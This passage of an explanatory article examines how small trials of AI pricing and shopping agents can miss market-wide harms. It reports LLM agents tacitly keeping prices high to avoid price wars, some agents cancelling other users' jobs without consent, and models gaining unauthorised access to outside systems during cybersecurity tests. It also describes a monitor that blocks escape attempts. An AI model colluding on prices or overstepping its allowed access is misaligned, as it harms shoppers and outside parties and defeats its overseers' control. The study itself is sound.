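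Each item cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, the level at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers compared two prompts, both of which instructed the agent to maximise long-run profit. The "profit prompt" added an instruction to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, while the "undercutting prompt" added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran 21 markets with each prompt and averaged prices over the last 50 periods.

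Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and substantially higher with the profit prompt, which sometimes pushed prices above the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

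Fear of a price war partly explains the high prices. Two firms that both charge 1.79 earn about 32.5 each per period. A firm that cut its price to 1.60 would earn 35.9 if its rival stayed at 1.79, but only 22.3 if the cut led both firms to charge the competitive price. To test whether such fears affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then chose a higher price. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, more strongly with the profit prompt.

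When an agent with the profit prompt competed with one given the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. Yet two profit-prompt agents earned more in total than two undercutting agents. A trial at partial adoption, with both prompts in the same market, would therefore make the profit prompt look like the worse choice for firms, even though it earns firms more and is worse for shoppers once everyone uses it.

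Bidding agents behaved similarly. In a repeated auction where the winner pays its own bid, two agents that value the item equally should bid so high that the winner makes almost no profit. They did so when their instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. When the instructions stressed that lower bids cost less, each agent kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value.

### Which remedies worked in simulation?

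In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran the pricing experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of the markets using it ended above the competitive level. But prices were less extreme than with GPT-4, and the average price with the undercutting prompt was slightly below the competitive level.

Garra then tried three remedies, with seven markets for each prompt and remedy. The first warned the agents in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. The second reduced a firm's profit by its expected damages, which were the probability of detection times the firm's accumulated overcharges. The agents saw the lower profit but did not know the formula. The third added another seller, which chose random prices centred on the old competitive level.

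The index in the table is (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price), so 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly.

| Remedy | Price, profit prompt | Index, profit prompt | Index, undercutting prompt | Profit-prompt markets above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
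| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

A third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38, and the last row uses that benchmark. Garra calls the results exploratory, and seven markets are too few to be confident about the ranking. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, asking the agents to discount the future did not lower prices, which stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

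Another possible reason small trials miss this harm is that a control firm that ignores the treated agents' signals may keep prices down, as the random third seller did. Prices might rise only after the company replaces that last untreated rival, though this is an inference from a simulation.

### How price experiments can raise prices

Prices can also rise when no firm fears retaliation. Many pricing systems learn by varying a price, recording sales and fitting a line through the results. If a firm leaves rivals' prices out of that calculation, it can conclude that customers don't mind paying more when sales held up because rivals raised their prices too.

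Suppose two rival shops face the same demand as the two product groups in the earlier retail example. Each shop sells 100 − 4 × (own price) + 2 × (rival's price) units and has no costs. The competitive price is £16.67, and a single owner of both shops would charge £25 in each.

1. Both shops charge £20 and sell 60 items.
2. Shop A tries £19 and £21 while shop B stays at £20. Shop A sells 64 and then 56, so it correctly estimates that each extra £1 loses four sales. Its best price appears to be £17.50.
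3. Now suppose shop B runs the same test at the same times. Shop A sells 62 when both charge £19 and 58 when both charge £21, so each extra £1 seems to lose only two sales.
4. Shop A's best price now appears to be £25. Shop B reaches the same conclusion, and both shops charge the monopoly price without ever having communicated.

Partial overlap has a smaller effect. If the rival's price rises by an average of r pounds whenever a shop's own price rises by £1, the shop estimates that it loses 4 − 2r sales. The two shops then settle at a price of £100 / (6 − 2r), which is £16.67 when r is 0, £20 when r is 0.5 and £25 when r is 1.

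Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, prove a general version of this result for sellers that keep running small price tests. Sellers can end up synchronizing their tests without planning to. A platform may limit how often they can update prices, pricing software may send changes to many clients at once, and many sellers change prices together during sales events such as Black Friday.

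In the model, prices return to the competitive level if rivals' tests are independent, or if every seller observes all its rivals' prices and includes them in its calculation. When small sellers track one dominant seller but not each other, tests that move together can push prices below the competitive level.

This bias probably grows with adoption, though that too is an inference. In a 5% trial, few of a seller's rivals run the same agent on the same schedule, so r is close to zero. At 80% adoption, most rivals might run the same agent on the same schedule.

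### Do independent experiments solve the problem?

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that prices can rise even if every firm's tests are independent. In their model, firms test random prices only at the start. Each firm then repeatedly fits a line to its own price and sales history and charges the price that looks best.

Suppose the two shops first run small independent tests around £10, where each sells 80 items. Both correctly estimate that charging £1 more loses four sales, so both move to £15. Each now sells 70. Because the £5 increase lost only ten sales, each shop concludes that charging £1 more loses two sales and that its best price is £25. At £25 each sells 50, as it predicted, so neither has reason to doubt its estimate.

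This example squeezes the process into two jumps. Baek and colleagues analyse a gradual version in which each new price changes the estimates only slightly. They prove that prices end above the competitive level if the firms' initial tests centre on similar prices on the same side of it. With two firms, this covers at least a quarter of the possible starting points. If all firms start from the same average price and their tests are very small, the final price depends on where they start:

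- If they start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, they end at the monopoly price.
- If they start between the two, they stay where they started.

Repeating the tests can make the problem worse. With two firms, a second round of testing would produce prices above the competitive level, whatever the starting point. Prices also rose above that level in many simulations of the Boston rental market that used realistic differences between flats and tenants.

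Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, are more optimistic. They also study sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, but theirs never stop testing prices of their own. If the random price variations stay large enough, prices return to the competitive level, although each seller permanently loses some revenue to testing. If the variations shrink too quickly, chance decides whether prices end up near the competitive level, near the monopoly level or somewhere in between.

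The two papers are compatible. When testing stops, the data still show prices rising together, and nothing corrects the resulting error. Continued independent testing adds data in which a seller's price changes while its rivals' prices, on average, stay the same.

Wu and Zeevi also find that sellers who include rivals' prices earn more than those who ignore them. Firms would have a good reason to include them, which would bring prices back to the competitive level. But firms would need to know the relevant prices, and Light and Wang point out that a seller on Amazon may also compete with other websites and local shops.

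Shoppers can overpay while pricing algorithms are learning, even if the market eventually becomes competitive. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn and care about the profits they earn while learning. It concludes that regulators can't rely on long-run convergence to prevent prices above the competitive level. A trial should therefore report the total overcharge during the trial as well as the final price.

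### High prices without collusion

A price above the competitive level may only mean that the agents trade badly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, using language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one item per round. Each buyer knew only the most it could pay, and each seller knew only the least it could accept. In theory, six items should sell at $2.00.

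The table shows the fifth and last round. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column is the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Traders | Average price | Trades | Price spread | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
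| People (Smith, 1962) | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% | not reported |

None of the model markets fully reached the competitive outcome. Prices were too high in the Gemini market and too low in the GPT-5.4 market, and many worthwhile trades never happened in either. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by a cent at a time and ran out of time before agreeing. The smallest model did best, though the experiment was not designed to test the effect of model size.

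Someone who saw only Gemini's average price of $2.24 might suspect the sellers of colluding. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against treating prices above the competitive level, or slow undercutting, as evidence of collusion.

Their warning applies less strongly to the study by Fish and colleagues, who first checked that GPT-4 could price well without a competitor. In that test, GPT-4 captured 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the later periods. The rewinding experiment also showed that concern about price wars raised prices, an effect that poor arithmetic would not explain. A company that finds high prices in a trial could run the same two checks on its own agent.

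The right remedy depends on why the agents overcharge. Expected legal damages might deter an agent from keeping prices high to avoid a price war, but they would not fix an agent that can't close a deal. Shoppers are overcharged in both cases, so a trial should count the overcharge as harm even before its cause is known.

### Races and crowding

Some group-level harms do not involve high prices. In Microsoft's simulated market, customer agents usually chose the first offer to arrive 10 to 30 times as often as the third. Even in the mildest case, they chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. Sellers could therefore gain more from replying faster than from improving their products or cutting their prices.

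The more orders agents place, the more reason sellers have to spend money on winning them. Suppose a restaurant handles 1,000 orders a month, earns £5 on each, and could pay £200 a month for a faster system that wins 10% more of the orders placed by agents. If agents place 5% of orders, the system brings in £25 and isn't worth buying. If they place 80%, it brings in £400, so every restaurant has a reason to buy it. Once they all have it, none is faster than the others and each is £200 a month worse off. A trial in which agents place only 5% of orders would not show this loss, because no restaurant would have bought the system.

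Consumer welfare also fell in Microsoft's simulation when agents received 100 search results instead of three. It fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

Agents can also interfere with each other when they share a resource that has no price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each serve one user against a single coordinator that serves everyone. It tested both in 77 simulated scenarios, including researchers sharing a computing budget and patients competing for appointments at a full clinic.

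With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result even though the agents could message each other, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%, so a trial with only a few agents would have missed most of the inaction.

Group totals can hide harm to individuals. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that tracked only total output would count this behaviour as an improvement.

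Some of these failures were easy to fix. At the clinic, success meant booking an urgent patient by the deadline and rebooking whoever lost their slot. The Opus 5 team succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%. The team's success rate rose to 95.3% after the researchers told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. But the fixes differed between settings, so a company has to find the failure before it can write the right instruction.

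### How rare can a harm be before a trial misses it?

Some harms are serious but rare, such as an agent emptying its owner's account. If a trial covers n independent purchases and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 purchases without a failure, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures a day for an agent that makes a million purchases a day.

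Reviews therefore have to be large. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Even if a review of that size had found nothing, the true rate of incidents could have been about 1 in 47,000.

A larger sample at 5% adoption won't reveal a harm that appears only at 80% adoption. To detect it, the company needs some markets where adoption is 80%, or a simulation it has good reason to trust.

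### No significant harm is not the same as little harm

Suppose a company decides that its pricing agent must not raise prices by more than 1%. One trial estimates a rise of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 3%. The rise is not statistically significant, but the agent should not pass because the interval includes rises above the limit. A larger trial also estimates 0.5%, with an interval from 0.2% to 0.8%. This rise is significant, but the agent passes because the whole interval is below the limit.

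Interference adds a further problem, because an ordinary interval leaves out bias. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, propose a rule that includes it. They consider a ride-hailing company that offers drivers incentives to work in some areas, which can draw drivers away from areas where passengers already wait longest. The company sets the largest loss of trips it will accept in those areas. It then calculates a cautious lower limit for the plan's effect there:

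lower limit = estimated effect − largest plausible bias − margin for sampling error

Suppose the company accepts a loss of up to ten trips. If the estimated loss is three trips, the bias could add four and the sampling margin is five, then the loss could be 12 and the plan fails the rule. Without the bias term, the company would put the worst case at eight and approve the plan. If no plan passes, the company keeps its current system.

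In simulations based on 3.1 million New York trips, 0.06% of the plans this rule selected broke the limit in the scenario where spillovers hurt only the underserved areas, compared with 16% when the company relied on the estimate alone. Because the rule is cautious, it selected no plan in about a quarter of the simulations. It can also fail if the company has overlooked a way that one area affects another.

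For the same reason, a company can't use data from 5% adoption to justify a launch at 80%. In its simplest form, the largest plausible bias is half the curvature of the effect times the square of the distance from the data. For the petrol stations, where the effect is 28p², the curvature is 56 and the distance from 5% to 80% is 0.75, so the bias could be 0.5 × 56 × 0.75² = 15.75 percentage points. That would exceed any sensible limit on price rises, so the company would first have to collect data at higher adoption shares.

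### When to stop, and who never agreed to take part

A company should decide before the trial what it will measure, how often it will check the results and what result will end the trial. Even if the agent does no harm, 20 independent checks at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The company can reduce this risk by setting a stricter threshold for each check, but it may reasonably tolerate more false alarms for harms that are hard to reverse.

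A single severe action calls for an immediate stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A shopping agent could have a similar monitor for payments above a limit.

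The company can't prevent supracompetitive pricing by blocking a single action, because each price may look reasonable by itself. It could instead raise adoption in steps, in whole markets, and pause whenever it can't rule out a price rise above its limit. Switching the agent off may not undo the harm at once. In Baek and colleagues' model, the misleading data stay in each firm's history, and rivals' agents would still be learning from their own histories.

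The people harmed may also have no connection to the company running the trial. Axios reported that models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests could reach outside systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The owners of those systems had not authorised the access, and Anthropic's user satisfaction records would not have revealed the problem.

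In a pricing trial, the outsiders are shoppers who pay more and rival firms whose customers or prices change. They can't opt out, because they don't know the trial exists. Testing for collusion by giving competing firms the same agent also carries a legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's warning that it is an antitrust red flag for a firm to adopt a pricing algorithm on the understanding that competitors use it too and that it will help stabilise prices.

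A company can reduce these risks by starting in simulation, running a short trial that begins in a few live markets, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. It should also record what people paid in the treated and control markets. If prices rise only where firms had the new agent, the company can estimate the overcharge and refund the shoppers it can identify.
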